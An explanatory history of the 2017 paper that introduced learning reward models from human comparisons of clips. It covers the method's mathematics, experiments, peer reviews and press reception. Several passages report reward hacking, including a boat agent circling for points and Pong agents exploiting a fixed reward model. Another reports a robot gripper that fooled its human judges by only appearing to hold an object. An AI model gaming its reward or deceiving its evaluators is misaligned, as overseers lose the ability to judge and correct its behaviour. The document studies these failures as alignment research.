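# How the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was received, then and since

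## What did the 2017 paper do, and why?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), describes a way to train a software agent when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. Six researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind posted the paper online on 12 June 2017 and presented it that December at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip looked better. They fitted a neural network to the answers and trained the agent on the network's scores. Researchers now widely cite the paper as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

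Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many steps, the training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever has brought the most reward. In deep RL, the agent is a neural network. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward, and it defines the agent's goal, because the agent has no other information about what anyone wants from it.

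A video game's score can serve as a reward function because it goes up when the player does well, but most tasks have no such score. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Someone would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number that rises only when it does the job properly, and it is not clear how. A designer can write a rough substitute, but the agent will then maximise that substitute even where it differs from what the designer wanted.

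In a 2016 OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the obvious aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the agent had found a way to score highly without doing what its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have prevented it.

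Alignment is the wider problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, later defined it more narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where he called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. RLHF is one approach to the problem. People judge a system's behaviour, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and RL then trains the system to get high scores from the reward model.

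### From a list of safety problems to an experiment

Christiano, Tom Brown and Amodei worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. By the time of the conference, Brown had moved to Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and Christiano and colleagues noted in the published version that he had done the work while at OpenAI. Christiano was at the start of his career. He received his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to Filan (2021).

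A year earlier, Christiano, Amodei and four others had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of safety research that someone could start on at once. It set out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example. Two of them lead directly to the 2017 paper. One is reward hacking, as when a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The other is scalable oversight, the problem of training a robot when a person could judge its work well but can't do so often enough. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a post announcing the survey, Christiano and Greg Brockman described the general aim as ensuring that AI systems "do what people actually want them to do".

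As an approach to scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed letting the agent see its reward only some of the time and training a model to predict the rest. They sketched three experiments of increasing difficulty. The first was a pendulum or cart-and-pole task with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes. The second used Atari games, where the agent would request the reward when seeing it would teach it the most. The third was a task with a more complicated reward, such as robot locomotion, where a human might supply the rewards directly. The 2017 experiments use all three kinds of task. The main change is that people compare clips instead of assigning rewards.

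Slides from January 2017, five months before the paper, provide further evidence of the motive. In them, Christiano (2017) called producing the reward function the "key challenge" in building an aligned version of RL. He proposed that an expert first train a weak agent, by demonstration or by feedback. The expert and agent would then work together, think for longer and reach better decisions, and the process would repeat. Learning from human feedback was one option for the first step, and the June paper does not go beyond that step.

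Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work in their introduction. First, RL had succeeded where a good reward function existed, and they argued that overcoming this limitation would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Their second reason was safety. They wrote that the difficulty of writing rewards underlies concerns that the objectives of RL systems will not match human values, and that a way to communicate real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. In their last sentence, they hoped that powerful RL systems could work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

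OpenAI and DeepMind both put safety first when they announced the paper. OpenAI's post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, opened with the claim that one step towards safe AI is to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's post, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), by Leike, Martic and Legg, presented the paper as the first result of a collaboration on technical safety. It named as a central question "how we allow humans to tell a system what we want it to do", and added that people also need a way to tell a system what they don't want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Martic, Legg and others, kept this focus on safety. It divided the alignment problem into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and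 training an agent on it, which is the same division as in the 2017 paper.

### How the method works

The most direct way to use human judgement would be to have a person score everything the agent does, but this was impractical because deep RL agents of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A person could instead demonstrate the task, and the agent could copy the demonstration or an algorithm could infer a reward function from it. But this requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can control a robot with many joints and a body nothing like their own. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. They learned a reward function from a modest number of human judgements and trained the agent on it. As they acknowledged, earlier work in preference-based RL had taken the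 same basic approach on much simpler tasks.

The method uses two neural networks. The policy turns observations into actions, and the reward model predicts a reward from an observation and an action. Three processes run at the same time, each supplying input to another.

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards. The authors used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots, with settings already known to work. The true reward never reaches the agent.
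2. The software cuts short stretches, called trajectory segments, out of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs, as clips. The person picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, by ordinary supervised learning, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

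As the agent changes, the clips change too, so people keep judging behaviour that the reward model has not met before.

A comparison contains no number, so the authors needed a rule to connect "this clip is better" with a reward at each step. They assumed that the chance of a person preferring a clip depends exponentially on the reward summed over the length of the clip. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, $\hat r$ for the reward model, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

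$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other, just as the gap between two summed rewards here gives the probability that a person picks one clip over the other.

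Suppose the rewards predicted for the first clip add up to 2 and those for the second add up to 1. The model then predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 73 per cent. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The level of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and the authors rescaled it to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing it to the agent.

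People also make mistakes at some rate, however obvious the choice is. To allow for this, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. The prediction in the example becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71 per cent.

Training the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predictions agree with the answers people gave. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair, which leaves $1-p$ for the second. Summed over the database $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons, the loss is

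$$L = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big[\, \mu(1)\ln p + \mu(2)\ln(1-p) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mu$ records the person's answer: $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$ if they choose the first clip, the reverse if they choose the second, and one half each for a tie. In the example, before the allowance for random answers, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31. Training then adjusts the rewards to make the surprising answer more probable. The 10 per cent allowance matters most for surprising answers, because it keeps the predicted probability of either answer from falling below 5 per cent, so a single careless click adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without the allowance, the penalty for a surprising answer would grow without limit as the gap between the clips' predicted rewards widened.

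The authors trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the data, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs people would compare, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and picked those on which the three models disagreed most. In the Atari runs, people compared 500 pairs from an agent acting at random before training began, and the rate of questions later fell by roughly half as the agent's playing time doubled.

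### What the experiments found

The authors ran two kinds of test. In the first, they chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and afterwards measured how much of the hidden reward the agent collected. They compared training on people's comparisons, on synthetic feedback (comparisons that a program answered from the true reward), and on the true reward itself, as in ordinary RL.

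The appendix of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes how the authors hid the reward from the agent. Atari games display the score on screen, so the authors blacked out that area in all seven games, along with the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also removed the signals that mark the end of an episode, because if an episode ends when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from this that falling is bad.

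Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the judging. They were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and were given a guide for each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the first priority was movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For the Atari games, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. They were applying a goal that someone else had spelled out, so the benchmark runs measure how well the method conveys a goal that its designers could already state.

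Christiano and colleagues tested the agent on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, ranging from a pendulum to a four-legged "Ant". With 700 comparisons from a person, the agent nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight, though training was less stable. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. Conference reviewers would question the explanation for this result. On Ant, human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

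The evidence for the human-feedback results is thin, however. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, so a gap between human and synthetic feedback on any one task may be due to chance. For lack of time, one author gave the feedback on two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

Atari was harder. The agents trained on seven games for 50 million time steps each, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With synthetic feedback, the method matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong from as few as 3,300 comparisons. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. It never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout, but it improved a good deal, often clearing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Human feedback worked about as well as the same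 amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and often about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40 per cent fewer labels. The paper suggests possible causes, including labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation.

On Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks changing their colours, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The authors thought that a clip under two seconds long might be too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly in the DeepMind post that in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout", the system "failed to work at all". The paper's account of Breakout was less harsh, and the authors stressed the improvement made with synthetic labels.

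In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human judgments did better than the one trained on the true score, and about as well as DQN, an older Atari algorithm. An agent exploring at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so ordinary RL with A3C, the algorithm family the authors used for Atari, gets little reward to learn from. The human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Researchers call such partial credit reward shaping. It can also backfire. DeepMind (2020) later explained the CoastRunners boat as a case of badly chosen shaping, in which the points for hitting targets changed which strategy was best.

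In the second kind of test, the authors had no reward function and trained agents on behaviour that the standard tasks do not reward. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars from roughly 1,300, although changes of scenery confused it.

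The backflip became the image associated with the paper. OpenAI reported that the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while its human judge spent less than an hour giving feedback. For comparison, the researchers took two hours to write a backflip reward by hand, a short formula that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor depending on height and other measurements. The formula worked, but they judged the result much less elegant, based on videos rather than a score. The researchers also compared the clips themselves for all three new behaviours, so the evidence that non-experts can teach the system comes from the benchmark tasks and doesn't extend to new behaviours.

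### Removing the parts one at a time

The authors ran an ablation study, removing or replacing parts of the method in turn to find out which ones mattered. They retrained with synthetic feedback, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for most of the Atari runs.

The agent did badly, and sometimes strangely, when all the comparisons were collected at the beginning instead of throughout training. In Pong it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. This happened because early clips show only what an untrained agent does. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, where the reward model's predictions become unreliable, and it trains towards whatever behaviour the model scores too highly. Leike and colleagues openly described this as reward hacking. The paper concluded that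 human feedback has to continue alongside RL and cannot come in one batch beforehand.

Amodei and colleagues had partly anticipated this the year before. They listed fixing a learned reward function before training as a possible defence against reward hacking, because the agent could not then influence it. They also warned that giving up later learning might create other weaknesses. The Pong volleys are one such weakness.

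The authors also tested what to ask people. On the robot tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame, so the authors chose the shortest length at which judging time grew steadily with clip length. With shorter clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Comparisons also worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

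Choosing the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed most did not clearly help, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing at random. The authors called this rule a crude approximation and left a better one to future work.

### Cost and acknowledged limits

The online version of the paper includes a cost estimate that the conference version lacks. Christiano and colleagues rented a machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month. An Atari run took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Making about 5,000 comparisons took a person about five hours, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that because the two costs were already close, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The estimate covers a single run and leaves out the researchers' own time, but it supports their central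 claim that learning from people had become affordable for state-of-the-art RL.

According to the paper, a person had to look at less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, while DeepMind's post put the figure at about 0.1 per cent. The paper's settings for Atari (5,500 pairs of clips, 25 time steps per clip, 50 million steps in all) work out at about 0.55 per cent.

Leike and colleagues thought even this was too much. They wrote that the number of clip pairs people had to review, several hundred to several thousand, would have to come down before the method could apply to real-world problems.

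The OpenAI researchers pointed to a different limit. The system performs only as well as the human judge's sense of what looks right, and in some settings the agent can learn behaviour that fools the judge. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth, a remedy specific to that camera angle and task.

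"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" called for future work on more efficient learning from preferences and a wider range of tasks. In its post, DeepMind also suggested letting people give feedback in natural language.

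## How new was it, and what did the conference reviewers think?

When the paper appeared, researchers had been training agents on human rankings and ratings for years. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and said their key contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep RL and teaching agents much more complex behaviours. Two of the three NIPS reviewers agreed that the paper's contribution was scale, but doubted that it was enough.

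### Learning from human judgements before 2017

One of the earliest systems discussed in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009. A person watches the agent act and rates its behaviour. TAMER learns a reward function from the ratings, and the agent can keep using that function when nobody is giving feedback. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues named two main differences. They used comparisons instead of ratings, and Knox and Stone had worked on tasks where an agent can learn a good policy orders of magnitude faster. In an earlier version, dated 13 July 2017, they also objected that TAMER uses its reward function myopically, choosing actions for their immediate reward and ignoring what follows. The conference version omits this objection and cites a 2013 paper by Knox and Stone called *Learning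 non-myopically from human-generated reward*, so the objection was probably too sweeping.

The earlier work closest to the 2017 method came from Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag. They published *Preference-based policy learning* in 2011, a more active version called APRIL in 2012 and, with Jean-Christophe Souplet, *Programming by feedback* in 2014. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 papers. However, Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways for the system to move), while the 2017 robot tasks have dozens.

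On small problems, Akrour's group could also assume a simple form for the reward. They described behaviour with features, quantities that a programmer had chosen and coded by hand, such as a cart's distance from its target. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ are the average values of these features when the agent follows a policy, the reward for that policy is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$$

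Learning what a person wants then means finding $k$ weights. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari agent only the pixels on the screen, with no hand-coded features, so their reward model had to learn what mattered in the picture.

Akrour's group also asked people to compare complete runs, whereas the 2017 paper used short clips. The 2017 paper estimates that its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth of the time.

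In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed asking people a very similar kind of question, and Christiano and colleagues said that their way of collecting feedback closely followed it. But Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assumed that the person has in mind a target policy that is a linear function of hand-coded features, and that the reward measures how close the agent comes to it. They used Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible target as answers arrive, and then acted on the most probable one without doing any reinforcement learning. The answers came from their own statistical model rather than from people. They could also reset the system to any state, which Christiano and colleagues could not do. In a task with many dimensions, a state picked at random is usually one the robot could never reach.

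In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for preference-based RL and an algorithm that improves a policy in repeated rounds. In 2016, Christian Wirth, Fürnkranz and others published a model-free method, which does not need a model of how the environment responds to actions. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists both papers without discussing how their methods work, and a reviewer later cited the 2016 paper.

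Two other groups had trained agents with feedback from real people. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a powered artificial limb, and in early 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues studied feedback that depends on the agent's current policy. Both groups' agents learned only during episodes in which a person gave feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of experience.

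The paper also cited work outside games and robotics. Of the ten papers it cited on learning from human ratings or rankings, two were about language, one by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues on dialogue control (2012) and one by Sida Wang, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning on language games (2016). Outside reinforcement learning, researchers had already used people's preferences to evolve pictures and computer players for Super Mario.

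This comparison with earlier work comes from authors who had an interest in stressing the differences, but the reviewers did not dispute the difference in scale. Even the most dismissive reviewer wrote that the paper dealt with "much higher dimensional problems".

### The three reviews

NIPS, now called NeurIPS, set a submission deadline of 19 May 2017 (NeurIPS, *NIPS 2017 Meeting Dates*, 2017). The reviewers therefore judged a text submitted more than three weeks before the paper appeared online. NIPS (2017) published three anonymous reviews, without scores or an author reply.

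Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance. The reviewer thought the problem important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community", even though it had little theory and no guarantees. The reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people do not judge clips strictly by reward but may instead judge value, meaning how promising a situation looks from that point on. Human comparisons would then contain a hidden form of reward shaping, which might explain why agents trained on comparisons sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. The reviewer also asked how the trajectories that people compared were produced, whether by a policy with some randomness or by starting runs in different states.

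Reviewer 2 wrote three sentences, arguing that the paper applied existing systems to larger problems, that others had already proposed learning from preferences, and that adding modern policy optimisation was a trivial extension "without any major difficulties". The reviewer did not discuss the experimental results or say whether NIPS should accept the paper.

Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but called its contributions "rather incremental". The reviewer hesitated to accept it mainly because they considered the method "not sufficiently different" from earlier preference-based RL, such as Wirth's 2016 work. They did not see much of an algorithmic advance in using a neural network for the policy and moving to MuJoCo and Atari. They were also troubled that synthetic feedback sometimes beat the true reward, calling this "highly unexpected", and asked for a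 more rigorous analysis.

Only Reviewer 1 explicitly recommended that NIPS accept the paper. The published record does not show how the conference weighed that recommendation against the other two reviews.

### Was scaling up a contribution in itself?

Reviewers 2 and 3 were right that the method's components were not new. Akrour's group had already learned a reward from comparisons, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already designed questions about pairs of trajectories, though they answered them with simulated feedback. Christiano and colleagues themselves called the formula that connects rewards with choices "a standard modeling assumption in preference learning". Their rule for choosing which pairs to show resembled one that Christian Daniel and colleagues had used in 2014. They ran existing RL algorithms with settings already known to work, and the only setting they adjusted was the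 entropy bonus in TRPO, an extra reward for keeping the agent's actions varied.

Christiano and colleagues also conceded in their appendix that a simpler reward model would have been enough for the robot benchmarks, because the reward function in each one is a second-degree polynomial of the input features. They chose a neural network because it could also handle goals that have no such simple formula, like the backflip.

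Reviewer 2's remark about difficulties is harder to defend. If someone had only replaced the hand-coded features in Akrour's method with a neural network, people would have had to watch thousands of whole trajectories. The reward would also have kept changing as the model learned, which can leave an RL agent exploring too little, so Christiano et al. raised the entropy bonus. And if all the comparisons had come at the beginning, the agent would have learned odd behavior like the endless Pong volleys. The remedies were simple, but someone had to find out which ones were necessary, and the ablation study provides evidence on this.

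Reviewer 3 was looking for a new algorithm, and the paper offered little by that standard, but it offered much more as an experiment. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had not tested their method on real people, and Akrour's group had not tried theirs on anything like an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues claimed to provide "the first evidence" that such techniques could scale economically to state-of-the-art RL, and the reviewers did not name an earlier paper that had done so. The experiments settled a practical question about cost and difficulty that nobody could have answered from the older algorithms alone.

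Other researchers were scaling up related methods at the same time. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes itself as part of a "recent trend" that included a 2016 paper by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel on inverse RL, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. This makes scaling up look like a less original step, but it also shows that researchers in the field already thought it was worthwhile.

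### Why did synthetic feedback beat the true reward?

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better on average than agents that received the true reward at every step. Reviewer 3 reasoned that this should be impossible. The program that answers the comparisons only picks the clip with the higher total reward, so its answers contain less information than the reward itself, and an agent that learns from them "should do strictly worse".

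The reasoning is right about information, but it doesn't follow that training will go worse. An RL algorithm with limited experience doesn't use its reward perfectly, and some rewards are easier to learn from than others. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped" because the reward model gives positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

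Suppose a robot earns reward for speed, and a clip shows it lean forward, push off and accelerate. The program's answer depends on the whole clip, so it does not identify which moment earned the reward. If robots that lean forward usually speed up soon afterwards, the reward model may learn to reward leaning too. An agent trained on this model gets credit for a useful movement immediately, before gaining any speed from it.

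This resembles Reviewer 1's idea about value, but it works without a human judge. A program that adds up rewards doesn't account for how promising a situation looks, so the shaping would have to come from how the model learns from clips. The paper does report signs that human judges shaped the reward in Enduro and on the Ant task. Ant's true reward already contained a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the human judgements.

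Reviewer 3 found an explanation based on a "smoother" learned reward unsatisfying. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the difference might also come from "subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards" or from entropy regularisation.

Details in the appendix make this second explanation plausible. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 1. They also said they added an entropy bonus when an agent was learning from the reward model. The bonus was 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. If the agents trained on the true reward went without this bonus, as the wording suggests, the two groups differed in more than the source of their reward. Some of the advantage could have come from better exploration rather than from learning from preferences.

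An obvious check would be to train agents on the true reward with the same scaling and bonus. None of the six variations in the ablation study does this, so the paper does not separate the two explanations. Reviewer 3 was therefore wrong that the result was impossible but right that it needed more analysis. The paper's main claim holds either way, because the goal was to do nearly as well as ordinary RL without seeing the reward, not to beat it.

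### What changed between July and December

The Chinese technology site Leiphone reported on 5 September 2017 that the NIPS 2017 decisions had just come out (杨, 2017, *刚刚,NIPS 2017 结果出炉,默默看各路大神公布喜讯*). The 13 July version of the paper therefore predates the decisions, and comparing it with the conference version shows what the authors changed around the time of review.

Several changes match the reviewers' comments. Besides the extra explanation for the synthetic-feedback result, the authors specified that the clips came from the agent's latest interactions with its environment, and added a footnote saying that trajectory segments "almost never start from the same state". This answers Reviewer 1's question about how they produced the trajectories. The authors also cited Wirth's 2016 paper a second time, among the work on learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards, but still did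 not explain how their method differed from it.

The main text does not directly answer Reviewer 1's other question. It reports how much true reward the agents earned but does not compare the learned reward with the true one. An agent may perform well even if the reward model is badly wrong about situations the agent never visits, so good performance does not show that the two rewards match.

After the reviews, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed no more novelty than before. Scaling up was still the "key contribution", and the discussion of earlier work was shorter. The revision dropped the sentence about four degrees of freedom, the discussion of MacGlashan's work and a list of four aims for the method, possibly to save space, since NIPS (2017) allowed nine pages of content in a final paper. It did give more credit in one place, by naming the Bradley–Terry model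 as the source of its formula, which the July version had not done.

The version now online combines parts of both texts. It credits Bradley and Terry and keeps the longer comparison with Akrour's group, but it lacks the second explanation for the synthetic-feedback result and the footnote about starting states. It therefore omits what looks like the most direct response to Reviewer 3.

The abstract on the conference's proceedings site also differs from the paper. In it, Christiano and colleagues write that people had to judge "about 0.1%" of the agent's behaviour, the same figure as in DeepMind's post, while the paper gives a more cautious one.

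### A poster, without a talk

NIPS accepted the paper as a poster. DeepMind (2017) listed the poster session for the evening of 6 December, but listed no talk for the paper. For the same day, it listed two oral presentations and four shorter spotlight talks on other papers by its researchers.

According to the conference's opening remarks, NIPS sent 3,240 submissions out for review and accepted 679, or 21 per cent. Of these, 40 were orals, 112 were spotlights and 527 were posters, so more than three-quarters of the accepted papers had no talk. The three best-paper awards went to work on a statistical test, a method of regularisation and games with hidden information.

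The organisers also found that 29 per cent of papers posted online were accepted, against 15 per cent of the rest. Among the papers posted online, the rate was 35 per cent for those that reviewers had seen there and 25 per cent for the others. Reviewers may favour authors they recognise, but stronger papers may also be more likely to go online, and the organisers noted that "many hypotheses" fitted the data. Christiano and colleagues posted their paper between the submission deadline and the decisions, and OpenAI and DeepMind publicised it on their blogs, so the reviewers could easily have learned who wrote it. Nothing in the three reviews indicates whether they did.

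## How did journalists and AI safety readers respond in 2017?

Technology reporters began writing about the paper on 13 June 2017, the day OpenAI announced it and almost six months before the poster session in Long Beach. Like OpenAI and DeepMind, they presented the work as safety research, but several wrote about robot uprisings, while the laboratories had written about badly chosen goals. People already worried about the risks of advanced AI also commented, mostly favourably, but few of them examined the experiments closely, and some had ties to the authors.

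### The first news reports

The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* came out on 13 June. Its reporter likened the backflipping robot to a bendy lamp post but otherwise described the work soberly, and passed on OpenAI's warning about the method's dependence on the human judge.

The Register saw cost as an obstacle, because cooking a meal or sending emails would need more human feedback than a backflip and could become expensive. Amodei suggested using semi-supervised learning, which combines a small number of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. He also suggested letting people give richer feedback, by using language or by pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour.

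Richer feedback would help because a choice between two clips carries little information. Ignoring ties, each choice carries at most one bit, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip therefore carry at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes, which is enough to store a sentence of about twenty words. A judge who can explain what is wrong with a clip can give the system much more information at once.

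Amodei told The Register that the results so far covered only very simple environments. He thought the method could help with tasks whose reward is hard to put into numbers, such as driving, organising events, writing and tech support. People now use chatbots trained with RLHF for writing and tech support, but language models don't appear in the article.

A day later, The Verge published *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*. The article opened with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful AI is told to make paperclips and turns all the Earth's resources into them. The reporter then compared the judge's work to an eye test, in which an optician swaps lenses and keeps asking whether the view is better or worse. The reporter was most impressed that the judge needs no knowledge of programming or AI, and listed the time that judging takes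 as the first drawback.

The Verge also spoke to Markus Wulfmeier, a robotics researcher at Oxford who had no part in the project. He said that for some simple tasks a programmer could define the goal more quickly, but he thought it "increasingly important to render human supervision more effective" and called the paper "a small step in the right direction". His reservation is fair for a task like making a robot run forwards, where a formula based on speed is enough, but less fair for the backflip, where the researchers preferred the result of training on human judgments to the result of using their own formula.

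Leike was more confident. He told The Verge that the method had already scaled from simulated robots to more complex Atari games, "which suggests that the system will scale further", and proposed more varied 3D environments as the next test. This was a reasonable hope, but the method had already started to struggle on Atari games. The Verge illustrated it with a clip of Qbert, without mentioning that DeepMind's announcement had named that game as a failure.

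### "The robot apocalypse"

Wired magazine covered the paper in July under the headline "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse" (cited in the reading list for Wiblin's 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Amodei's comments to the magazine were much calmer. According to Axios's summary of the story, he said that the best response to worries about AI was to "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", which he thought less frightening and saner than warning people about a problem that might arrive in 50 years.

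Other outlets framed the study around fears of AI turning on humans. Patel's article for the website Inverse, *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, presented it as a way to keep autonomous systems from rebelling. TechRadar's *Teaching machines not to cheat is the latest project of Google DeepMind* opened with the *Terminator* films and promised "fewer Skynets", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in those films. On 7 July, Engadget (2017) assured readers who feared that robots would exterminate or enslave them that they were not alone.

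The reporters also emphasized who was involved. All these outlets except The Register mentioned Elon Musk, a founder and major donor of OpenAI who was not an author of the paper. Most stressed that two leading laboratories had collaborated, which was notable because OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing very similar research. Amodei told Wiblin that the two had much the same general agenda and focus on safety, but that OpenAI was trying to stay smaller and hire more selectively.

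Some of the July reports got the method wrong. Patel wrote that the robot learned an elegant backflip in 45 minutes, compared with two hours for an awkward one with conventional RL. But the two hours were the time the researchers had spent writing a reward formula by hand, and the 45 minutes seem to be the time a person had spent judging clips. Patel's comparison makes the method look like a faster way to train a robot, when its advantage was that nobody had to write the formula.

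TechRadar did not mention the comparisons between clips. It used the paper's example of a robot scrambling an egg, and explained that someone has to add further rewards for cooking it evenly, seasoning it properly and keeping out the shell. This explains well why reward functions are hard to write, but TechRadar presented it as the researchers' recommendation. They had designed their method so that nobody would need to write such a list.

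Patel and Engadget contrasted the method with letting an AI work things out on its own, but the agent still learned by trial and error, and people supplied only the goal. Engadget left out the reward model and described only trainers who give positive feedback when the AI solves a problem the way they want.

This omission affects Engadget's verdict that the work was an "encouraging breakthrough" but "not widely applicable" because human feedback took up too much time. That would obviously be true if a person had to reward every success, but the reward model kept the amount of human judging manageable. Still, Engadget's verdict was close to the view of Leike and colleagues, who also thought the method needed too many comparisons for real-world use.

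Patel, TechRadar and Engadget included no quotes from interviews of their own. The Register and Axios quoted only Amodei, so Wulfmeier was the only outside researcher whose opinion appeared in these reports. Journalists had few other sources of independent opinion because the conference had not yet published its reviews.

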